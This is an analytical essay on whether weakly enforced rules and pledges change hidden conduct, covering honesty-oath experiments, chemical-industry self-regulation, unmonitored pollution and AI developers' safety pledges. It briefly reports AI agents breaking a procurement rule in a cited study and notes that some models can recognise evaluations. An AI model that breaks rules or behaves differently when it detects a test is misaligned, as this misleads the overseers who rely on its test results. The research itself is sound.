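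Weakening or repealing a rule would also help show why developers had followed it. Those that had internalised the norm should keep following it for at least a while, whereas those that had feared a lawsuit should comply less once the legal risk has gone. If developers were coordinating, each should continue for as long as it expects its rivals to, so private surveys of what developers believe about each other could help explain the result.

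Conduct that will stay hidden permanently is the hardest to study in a company, because most company decisions leave records. Experiments with individuals can come closer to that condition, because a researcher can design them so that nobody, including the researcher, knows who cheated.

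## Do people keep rules and promises when cheating cannot be traced to them?

Many people stay honest even when nobody could prove that they cheated, and promising to be honest makes people slightly more honest. In the largest recent experiments, a promise improved honesty by a few percentage points in tasks that involved small sums of money and lasted a few minutes. Most of this evidence is about promises people make themselves rather than laws made by others.

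### Cheating that nobody can trace

Researchers can measure cheating without identifying the cheats by using a private task with known odds. Suppose 600 people each roll a die at home and earn £1 for reporting a six. About 100 of them should roll one. If 200 report a six, roughly 100 of the 500 who didn't roll one lied, or one in five. Nobody can ever find out who lied, whereas almost anything a company does could be discovered later.

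Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2023), in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, ran seven online studies in which cheating could not be traced to individuals, with 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico. Participants rolled a die or made a choice in their heads, then reported a result that determined their bonus. Some first signed an oath that the information they gave was true. Across the studies, the oath lowered the odds of dishonesty by 21% (95% confidence interval 12% to 28%).

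In the last study, Americans working alone rolled two dice in each of ten rounds and could earn a bonus only when the numbers matched. Honest players would report a match in about 17% of rounds. Participants reported matches in 32% of rounds without an oath and 27% with one. If nobody hid a genuine match, people falsely reported a match in about 18% of losing rounds without the oath and about 12% with it, so the oath prevented roughly a third of the lies.

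The effect was statistically significant in five of the seven studies. In another, 755 people each rolled a die once. Those working alone reported an average of 4.69 with the oath and 4.64 without it, while honest reports would average about 3.5. That study could have detected only a much larger effect, and the researchers stopped it early when they saw that the effects were tiny or in the opposite direction.

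Two details of the design also make the comparison harder to interpret. Signing meant typing a name or a participant number, which may have made people feel identifiable even though their rolls were not. The researchers also excluded people who filled in the oath incorrectly. Only the oath groups could make this mistake, so the exclusion may have removed some careless participants from those groups but not from the others. The researchers also report analyses that include these people.

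People can also skip hidden work. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, online workers flipped a coin and reported how many heads they got. The researchers identified shirkers by how long each worker spent flipping. Among workers who took no oath, those who were young or male were more likely to over-report and to shirk. Someone who reports ten flips after two seconds probably didn't make them, and an AI developer's computing logs could similarly reveal a skipped safety test.

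### Cheating that the researchers could trace

In a much larger experiment, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) gave up this secrecy to learn exactly who cheated and by how much. *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good* tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, and a journal version followed, *The effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* (2025). Participants earned money in a short sorting task, reported their income, and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Although the researchers knew everyone's true income, 31% of the people who took no oath under-reported theirs.

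On average, people reported 82.3% of their income without an oath and 86.2% with one. The difference is 0.09 standard deviations, well below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small. In the seven studies where cheating could not be traced to individuals, the effect is about 0.13 standard deviations.

The oath still worked where the researchers could not check whether a participant had been honest, which suggests that some people keep promises for reasons other than protecting their reputations. The tasks and participants differed, so the two figures are not precise enough to show that oaths work better when no one can check.

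Previous research had found that people cheat substantially less when researchers can trace them, which is partly why Zickfeld and colleagues chose private tasks for the seven earlier studies. The oath seems to have a small effect, much smaller than the effect of being observed.

### Which promises worked

The wording of the oath changed its effect. The table gives eight of the 22 groups in the tax experiment.

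| What the oath contained | Average share of income reported | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| A plain promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| A promise to report income from the sorting task honestly | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| The plain promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| The plain promise, plus a statement that most people think honest reporting is right | 87.0% | 24.3% |
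| The plain promise, plus a statement that 89% of earlier participants were honest | 86.7% | 23.4% |
| The plain promise, plus "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| The plain promise, plus an appeal to the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Of the oaths that Zickfeld and colleagues tested, a promise to be honest about one named act worked best, cutting the share of tax lost from 21.9% to 11.6%. Appeals to character and trust did little, and the researchers suggest this is because people in an anonymous setting have few chances to impress anyone. Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, recommends in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion* that an oath be as specific as possible. Vague wording may therefore make a company's staff less likely to keep its safety promises, as well as making the promises harder to enforce.

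The statement that misreporting is forbidden comes closest to a norm-signalling rule, because it told participants the rule and the oath itself threatened no penalty. Zickfeld and colleagues estimate that it raised compliance by 4.4 percentage points over the plain promise, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing so many oaths. Everyone who read the statement also made a promise, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when they only learn that a rule exists.

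Expressive theories of law hold that a rule can change behaviour by revealing what other people think or do. The two oaths about other people's views and conduct tested something close to this, and did about 2 points better than the plain promise. With roughly a thousand people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to almost 5 points. Some earlier studies found that information about other people's views or conduct reduced dishonest reporting, while other experiments and field studies found no effect. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that making a promise about a norm may help people to internalise it, but they have not yet tested this by giving people the same information without an oath.

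Experts were poor at predicting which wording would work. Researchers in the project had chosen 20 of the oaths from 98 suggestions, but their forecasts of which would do best barely correlated with the results (0.07). Finance professionals and members of the public also failed to identify the most effective oath. Legislators and companies that draft safety rules would probably predict no better which wording works unless they tested it.

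### How much weight the oath results can bear

All 21 oaths did better than no oath, but this is weaker evidence than 21 separate comparisons would be, because the researchers compared every oath with the same 953 people who took none. The margin of error on that group's average is about 2 points either way. If those people happened to be 2 points less honest than usual, every oath would look 2 points better than it was, and the true average effect would be half the measured one.

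The sums at stake were also tiny. Participants evaded a total of £737.96, or 14.2% of the tax due, which puts the average tax bill at about 24 pence. People who keep a promise when 24 pence is at stake may still break one when keeping it would mean losing a bonus or a year's work.

Part of the effect may also fade quickly. People who took the oath just before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it, while those who took it earlier, before the sorting task, declared 85.0%. This gap is smaller than the roughly 5 points that Zickfeld and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. But it arose within a single online session, and a safety pledge has to influence decisions for years. Zickfeld and colleagues leave open how long the effect of an oath lasts.

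Estimates have shrunk as the research has improved. A meta-analysis of 124 earlier results put the average effect of oaths, pledges and honour codes at 0.27 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings cut this to as little as 0.14, and the large tax experiment then found 0.09. Zickfeld and colleagues also cite failed replications and research fraud as reasons to doubt the earlier literature. Field studies of oaths against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud found mixed effects or none. Thielmann herself says it is difficult to generalise from the tax game to real tax evasion.

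### What a small fine might do

The oaths relied on a promise, so these experiments provide little evidence on whether a small fine would strengthen or weaken the effect. In Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, cite it as a case where people treated a fine as a price that gave them permission. The study is good evidence that a small fine can crowd out a sense of obligation, but it is weaker evidence about conduct that nobody sees, because the staff could see who was late.

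Okamoto and colleagues tested theories of deterrence, legitimacy and expressive law on AI agents. Twelve language models acted as purchasing assistants under a regulation favouring certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. Across different wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Mentioning a small and unlikely fine often lowered compliance, in one case from 100% to 34%, while news that a regulator had fined another company raised it in several models. Each theory explained part of the pattern. The results may help a business choose among models, but they are not evidence about what motivates the people who build them.

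### Software developers and their code of ethics

Software developers are closer to the people who make hidden decisions at AI companies. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, publishes a code of ethics meant as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code changes the decisions of 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as a lead developer. In each of 11 short scenarios, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

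About half of the students and professionals read a short version of the code and learned that the company's culture rested on it. The others learned only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario, among either students or professionals. Participants only said what they would do, with nothing at stake, so the study did not test how people act when unobserved.

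One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars run more cleanly when it detected an inspection. The published counts imply that 43% of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics would write the test-evading software, compared with 38% of those who had not. Almost all the professionals (100 of 105) also said ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation, but this view evidently did not stop many of them from choosing to cheat a test.

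The study is too small to show that the code has no effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more on a question that splits people evenly. For comparison, the best oath in the tax experiment reduced the share of people who cheated by 13 points. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the study compared a detailed ethical message with a general one.

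Vignettes would be weak evidence even with thousands of participants. Refusing an improper request on a questionnaire has no consequences, so people can easily give a better answer than they would at work. If a code had improved the answers, it might only have taught participants which answer sounded right. A code could also leave private answers unchanged but still help a developer who wants to refuse a manager's request and needs a reason to cite. McNamara and colleagues list this among the benefits of a code, but a questionnaire that people fill in alone cannot measure it. Among earlier vignette studies in other fields, several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others found no effect.

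Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the ACM result to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) had already argued on theoretical grounds that AI guidelines "most often" do not influence decisions. They may well be right, but the ACM result is weak evidence for their view because it is a null result from 168 questionnaires.

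Corrêa and colleagues describe an interview study by Vakkuri and colleagues of three Finnish healthcare start-ups, where developers accepted transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it. One excerpt reads, "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule." Three companies are a small sample, but the interviews show a gap between what developers valued and what their projects required of them. A questionnaire about an imaginary employer could not have found this gap.

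In the ACM study, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Knowing about the scandal may not explain this gap, since students who follow such news may differ in other ways. Still, knowing about a real case in which cheating was exposed could plausibly affect people more than a list of principles, by making the harm vivid or by reminding them that hidden software can be discovered.

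### What carries over to companies

Some hidden choices inside an AI company, such as how long a tester keeps looking for a flaw, resemble a private die roll, and a sincere promise might change them. But in the experiments, the people tempted to break the promise had made it themselves, whereas testers promise nothing when their chief executive signs a safety pledge. Since 2015, the Dutch financial sector has dealt with this by requiring every employee to take an oath to put the interests of clients and society above their own.

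Employees also share the gains from a broken rule with their colleagues, and this seems to weaken promises. In their die-roll studies, Zickfeld and colleagues gave some participants a partner whose bonus depended on the same reports. People with both a partner and an oath cheated about as much as people with neither. In the study with matching dice, pairs reported a match in 37% of rounds without an oath and 36% with one. In more than half of the pairs with an oath, only one person had taken it, which may explain why it had so little effect. A company where only the safety team feels bound by a framework would have the same problem.

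In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, future managers could send another player a false message, and the researchers could see who lied. An oath reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance, but the share of people who were honest throughout more than tripled. The oath more than halved lies that helped the sender at the other player's expense, but had much less effect on lies that benefited both players. Releasing a model early can likewise please both the developer and its customers while putting people who have no say in the decision at risk.

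*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives further reasons to expect a weaker effect in AI companies. Large teams build AI systems, so faults are hard to trace to one person, and developers may never learn what harm their choices caused. Mittelstadt cites research finding that people behave less ethically when they are further from their victims. In the tax experiment, by contrast, each person made one simple decision, and several of the more effective oaths spelled out who would lose by it.

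Fear of later exposure gives companies a reason to comply that people in die-rolling experiments lack, so companies may follow a rule more closely than those experiments suggest.

An oath's effect on a company also depends on how the company combines its employees' decisions. In the tax experiment, about 69% of people reported honestly without an oath and 75% with one. If a safety procedure works only when five people all do their part honestly, and each decides independently at those rates, an oath raises the chance of success from 15% to 24%, so the procedure still usually fails. If instead any one honest person out of five can stop an unsafe release, the chance that at least one does so is already 99.7% without an oath, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Colleagues influence each other, so these figures would not hold exactly in a real company, but in this example, giving each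 person the power to stop a release makes far more difference than the oath does.

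## Have weakly enforced rules changed what firms in other industries did unseen?

American chemical companies that joined their industry's voluntary safety programme cut pollution no faster than companies that stayed out, and may have cut it more slowly. News of penalties against other firms has changed firms' behaviour more, at least where workers could punish an employer for a bad safety record. Governments collect figures on emissions and workplace violations in these industries, so researchers can compare what firms did with what they promised.

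Only the chemical programme was strictly a norm-signalling rule. The other studies concern laws with real penalties, but they help show how much firms' conduct depends on who is watching.

### The chemical industry's pledge

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's reputation suffered, and by 1990 only 14% of the American public viewed it favourably, down from 30% in 1980. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*).

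The codes covered companies' activities but did not specify results. The pollution code, for instance, required continuing reductions in waste but did not say how much, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes. AI developers' self-written frontier safety frameworks have much the same design.

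King and Lenox measured the results with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their releases of hazardous chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its type, and a company counted as improving if its plants' emissions fell relative to that benchmark.

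Large companies, well-known companies and companies with high emissions for their type of plant were more likely to be members. Members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. When King and Lenox controlled for the lasting characteristics of each firm or plant, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up its members' progress.

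Over the same period, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Comparing the totals before and after 1989 doesn't show that the pledge caused this, because members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry improved faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the attention of campaigners and customers towards the companies outside it.

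The hardest problem for any such study is that companies chose whether to join. Some may have joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Others may have joined because they were about to cut pollution anyway, which would make it look more effective. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001.

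Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method relies on companies joining the programme as a whole, while each plant has its own circumstances. Suppose local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then costs the company less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to end up in the programme. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana. They used such differences to compare plants whose membership had little to do with their own prospects for cutting pollution.

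They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel more than three years of that decline.

That figure is less certain than its precision suggests. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of its calculations and an increase of 7% to 9% in toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee in several others. In the raw figures for the 1990s, this measure fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% a year among non-members. The conclusion that membership did harm therefore depends heavily on the statistical correction for who joined.

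The correction also assumes that a company's plants do not learn from each other. If the New Jersey plant passed on what it had learned, the Louisiana plant would pollute less for reasons unrelated to the programme. In that example, though, the error would make Responsible Care look more effective than it was, so it could not explain an apparent increase in pollution.

All these studies also rely on emissions that the plants themselves reported. King and Lenox point out that members may have looked dirtier than other companies because they reported more carefully. If joining made a company report more honestly, that improvement in its hidden conduct would appear in the data as higher emissions. Together, the studies give good reason to doubt that the pledge reduced members' pollution, but weaker reason to think it increased pollution.

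King and Lenox suggest how a safety pledge could make things worse. A common programme hides differences in how companies respond to public pressure, which outsiders could otherwise use to tell careful firms from careless ones. After an accident, a careless company can also cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. This protection is useful only while outsiders struggle to judge each company's performance, and it lets gaps between policy and practice go unnoticed.

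The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members' safety performance improved. Explosions wreck a company's equipment, injure its staff and are almost impossible to hide, whereas steady toxic releases mostly harm other people. King and Lenox had expected shared advice to help when a practice benefits the company that adopts it as well as the public. A pledge may therefore change hidden conduct mainly where it teaches companies how to protect themselves.

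### Whether outside checks helped

From 2005 the association required every member to have an outside auditor certify its management system, an independent check that critics had asked for. The first audit was due by the end of 2007, and certification had to be renewed every three years. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' plants with those at other chemical plants. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification.

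This may be because of what the auditors examined. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in a draft with almost the same title, note that the standard required companies to have processes for setting environmental goals and checking progress towards them. It did not set a level of emissions, so a company with modest goals could pass if its paperwork was excellent.

Certification may also have come too late to make much difference. By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, so the law already required most of what the auditors checked.

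Audits of this kind have worked better elsewhere. The chemical industry modelled its own certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues consider Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) the most systematic studies of that standard, and both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Managers probably make more use of an audit they want, and the certified plants had volunteered for theirs, while Responsible Care members had to accept audits to stay in their trade association.

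Nuclear power is a more hopeful example of self-regulation. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at American reactors. The institute had few members, and government regulation limited competition among them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its own assessment of a member to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

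Drawing on such cases, King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. The results for chemical plants after 2005 suggest that the third party has to examine the harm itself, or at least something closely tied to it. This is a concern for the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no single method of testing.

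### Air quality on unwatched days

Air pollution is a rare case where researchers can measure the same places when officials are watching and when they are not. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges whether each county's air meets national limits. Counties that fail face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal approval for highway projects. To save money, the agency lets many monitoring sites measure particulates (tiny particles such as soot) on only one day in six. It publishes the dates before the year begins.

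*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to estimate particulate pollution around these sites on all six days of the monitoring cycle. Its main sample covers 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so a regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days is probably a response to the schedule.

| Monitoring sites | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
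|---|---|
| Monitored one day in six | 1.6% |
| The same sites, after a month above the annual limit for fine particulates | More than 7% |
| Monitored one day in three | Less than 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Monitored every day (a check, using the one-in-six calendar) | None detected |
| Mostly one day in six, for pollutants without a legal limit | None detected |
| Formerly one day in six, after the monitor closed | None detected |

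The differences appear only where someone had a reason to hide pollution, so coincidence is unlikely. Zou doubts that factories coordinated with each other, because they rarely see the previous month's readings and the EPA judges counties rather than individual plants. Local governments have both the information and the motive. They were about 10% more likely to begin a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he examined, so warnings probably explain only a small part of the differences.

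Zou also looked at what happened when monitors closed. Pollution rose on the days they would have been running and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that monitoring had made the air cleaner mainly on the days it covered. If the only improvement is 1.6% on one day in six, the air people breathe is about 0.3% cleaner on average, while the official record shows the full 1.6%.

The Clean Air Act can still reduce pollution on unwatched days, because a filter that a factory installs to meet a legal limit works whether or not a monitor is on. Some polluters may also have changed their emissions between watched and unwatched days by more than the 1.6% gap, because much of the pollution near a monitor comes from sources that nobody can switch off for a day. The satellite passes only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, so it does not measure pollution after sunset, when some polluters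 emit more, according to research that Zou cites.

Whoever runs a pollution monitor can choose when it operates. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where clusters of them showed signs of strategic shutdowns. Hiring a contractor to run the monitors may not solve the problem. According to *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of China, air pollution dropped clearly around the time that a city signed contracts to buy services from the firm assigned to run its monitoring stations. Such contracts are unlikely to clean the air, so the timing raises doubts about the firm's independence.

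Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests, which let the cars pass the tests and then exceed the legal limits on the road. Researchers helped expose the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Zou cites the scandal as an example of how polluters respond when they can anticipate a regulator's checks.

The Volkswagen case illustrates how little even a very large fine deters people who think they are unlikely to be caught. The law Volkswagen broke carried heavy penalties, so the case is not evidence about weak rules in particular.

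### What managers take from other firms' penalties

A penalty against one firm might change conduct at others by frightening them or by showing them what society expects. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 American facilities. They chose facilities in the same industry and the same state or region as one of eight cases that the EPA had publicised in 2000. In one case, an executive at a Denver electroplating company had let metals flow into the city's sewers for years despite 56 warnings. The penalties included a $250,000 fine and a 12-month sentence.

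Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry, although 89% could remember at least one fine against some other company. When asked to estimate the company's fine in a case like the one in their industry, 68% of those who gave a figure were too low by a factor of about ten. Yet 63% said that hearing about a penalty against another company had at some point led their own to act. Most of them had reviewed their environmental programmes, and about a third of all respondents reported installing new equipment.

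Fear of fines does not seem to have been the reason. Thornton and colleagues found little sign that managers who knew of more penalties saw a greater risk of detection and a fine, or that those who saw a greater risk did more. But managers who could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted.

Thornton and colleagues think news of a penalty mostly reminds companies that already intend to comply to check that their procedures work. It also reassures them that competitors who cheat get caught. In the game described earlier, where a developer tests only if it expects its rival to test, a publicised fine would work by raising that expectation. A rule that nobody enforces cannot provide this reassurance.

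The survey is weak evidence of what companies did, because managers described their own conduct and had reason to make it sound responsible. Conscientious managers may also remember more cases and make more improvements, even if remembering the cases does not cause the improvements. These companies had lived for decades under environmental laws with serious penalties, so past enforcement may partly explain their willingness to comply.

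Other evidence supports that last possibility. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers in the electroplating and chemical industries and concluded that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than individual cases. In a survey by Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, 38% of companies said they had made changes after hearing about inspections, and only 14% after hearing about penalties against other firms. A review of deterrence research on the EPA website adds that the effect of a regulator's reputation tends to fade, though it lists this finding as suggested but not proved.

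*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) provides stronger evidence because it does not rely on what managers said. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, began issuing press releases about firms with penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A firm with a penalty just below the cutoff had probably behaved much like one just above it, but only the firm above it received bad publicity. Johnson could therefore compare what happened at other workplaces after penalties just above and just below the cutoff.

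OSHA's press releases improved compliance at neighbouring firms, though they added nothing to the legal penalties those firms would face. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles. Injuries also fell. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

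The improvement appeared only where unions were strong. If a norm had caused it, with managers coming to see dangerous workplaces as wrong, conditions should have improved where unions were weak too. Johnson concludes that employers improved safety to avoid costly responses from their workers.

Norms may still have played a part by changing what workers were willing to tolerate. Workers can learn from a press release that the government considers a hazard unacceptable, and their union can then make demands that cost the employer money. Most of the hazards were hidden from the regulator on an ordinary day, but the people working beside them knew about them and could punish the employer in this way. These results therefore cannot show how a company behaves when no one who would object can see what it does.

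### How far the comparison with AI holds

Measurement is the most important difference between these industries and AI. A kilogram of a given chemical is the same at every plant, and a satellite can estimate air pollution without anyone's permission. AI safety testing has no comparable unit, and outsiders cannot tell from a distance whether a developer ran a test properly. Compliance when no one is watching should therefore be worse than in the chemical industry, because careless developers are less likely to be exposed and can more easily use a shared pledge as cover. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and warned that in many other industries such a study "would be almost impossible". Responsible Care did poorly even under those conditions, which is a bad sign for AI pledges.

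Vague standards have the small advantage of being harder to game precisely. The local governments in Zou's study knew which days would be monitored, and Volkswagen knew what the emissions test involved. A developer that cannot predict what a future investigator will ask about has some reason to be careful in everything it does. But developers mostly design and run their own tests, so this uncertainty probably does little to offset the lack of outside measurement.

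Even an honest AI developer's test results can mislead, because some models can recognise an evaluation although nobody set out to give them that ability. Volkswagen's cars could recognise a test only because engineers wrote software to do it.

The small number of leading AI developers should make weakly enforced rules more effective. A company with a large share of an industry suffers more of the damage when the industry loses public trust, so it has more reason to behave well even if others do not. King and Lenox give DuPont as an example in chemicals. Each developer also has a better chance of hearing what the others are doing when there are only a few. But AI developers race each other to release models, which increases the gain from skipping a step. American nuclear operators, which were also few, faced limited competition.

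News of a penalty should also reach more of the industry in AI. About 70% of the facilities in the survey by Thornton and colleagues had fewer than 100 employees, and larger companies were more likely to have acted after hearing about a penalty. The largest AI developers employ lawyers and policy staff who will learn about the first fine under SB 53 within hours. If penalties work mainly by reminding and reassuring firms, one well-publicised case could influence the whole industry, however small the fine, but developers will get no reminder or reassurance until it happens.

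If the chemical industry's experience carries over, pledges should improve security that outsiders can't see more than they improve unseen testing for dangers to the public. Protecting model weights from theft resembles preventing explosions, because the developer loses a valuable asset if the protection fails. Testing for a dangerous ability that would mostly harm people outside the company is more like cutting emissions.

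Pollution control is also easier to sustain than most AI testing, because a filter keeps working with little further thought once a factory has installed it. Developers have to repeat their tests for each new model, often with a release date approaching, which gives staff a new opportunity to cut corners each time. But testing leaves records, whereas a chemical that escapes on an unmonitored day may leave no trace, so the fear of being found out later should influence AI developers more than factory operators.

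The number of companies limits what researchers can learn. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had 14 years of data on more than 3,000 plants, and their estimate still changed considerably between drafts. Only about a dozen AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, and they differ in size, products and wealth. If a pledge raised or lowered hidden testing by 16% at all of them, no statistical comparison could detect it, so the evidence on AI has to come from checking each company's promises against what it did.

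## Did AI developers keep their public safety pledges?

Leading AI developers have kept many of the promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a safety framework or a report on a new model, though some acted late or published little of substance. There is far less evidence about promises concerning work inside the company. Four of the largest developers have also weakened their most demanding promise, to pause if their models became too dangerous.

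### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which signed a year after the first group. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

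OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The average was 52% in Wang and colleagues' preprint, but the version published in the AIES conference proceedings gives 54% in its summary and 53.3% in its results. By any of these figures, companies had public evidence for about half of what they had promised, on average.

Companies did best on promises that they fulfil by publishing something or joining a group.

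| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Establish or join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Have testers attack its models across all the listed risks | 2 |
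| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Security for model weights had the lowest scores of the eight commitments. Eleven companies scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The published summary gives an average of 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. The individual scores support the lower figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two indicators, which leaves one each for Google and Amazon. The total is 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

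A zero may mean that a company did nothing, or only that it published nothing. As Wang and colleagues point out, only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company may keep its defences secret to avoid helping thieves. A company that carried out all 30 promised actions but documented only 15 would score 50%, the same as a company that carried out only 15 and documented them all. Some of the companies with zeros also develop few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

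Scores can also overstate what a company did. All 16 companies received credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Fourteen received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but eight companies made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

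The study therefore measures disclosure and cannot show how companies behaved out of public view. Wang and colleagues left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. They also had no scores from before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the eight that joined two months later averaged 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments already suited the first group's business better.

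Vague wording made the promises easier to keep. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that a year later most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For instance, companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported faults. Google, Microsoft and Meta had such schemes but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

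Companies' own accounts show little about what the pledge changed. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, asked signatories for a statement on each numbered commitment. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, wrote that the company continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments" and described its testing in general terms. Google answered point by point but presented its list as building on work it had started in 2014. Neither company identified anything it would not have done without the pledge.

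### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it called for a specific document by February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted only twelve published frameworks, so at least four of the sixteen original signatories had published nothing that METR counted.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had none in summer 2026. It also urges Mistral, another original signatory, to publish a full framework.

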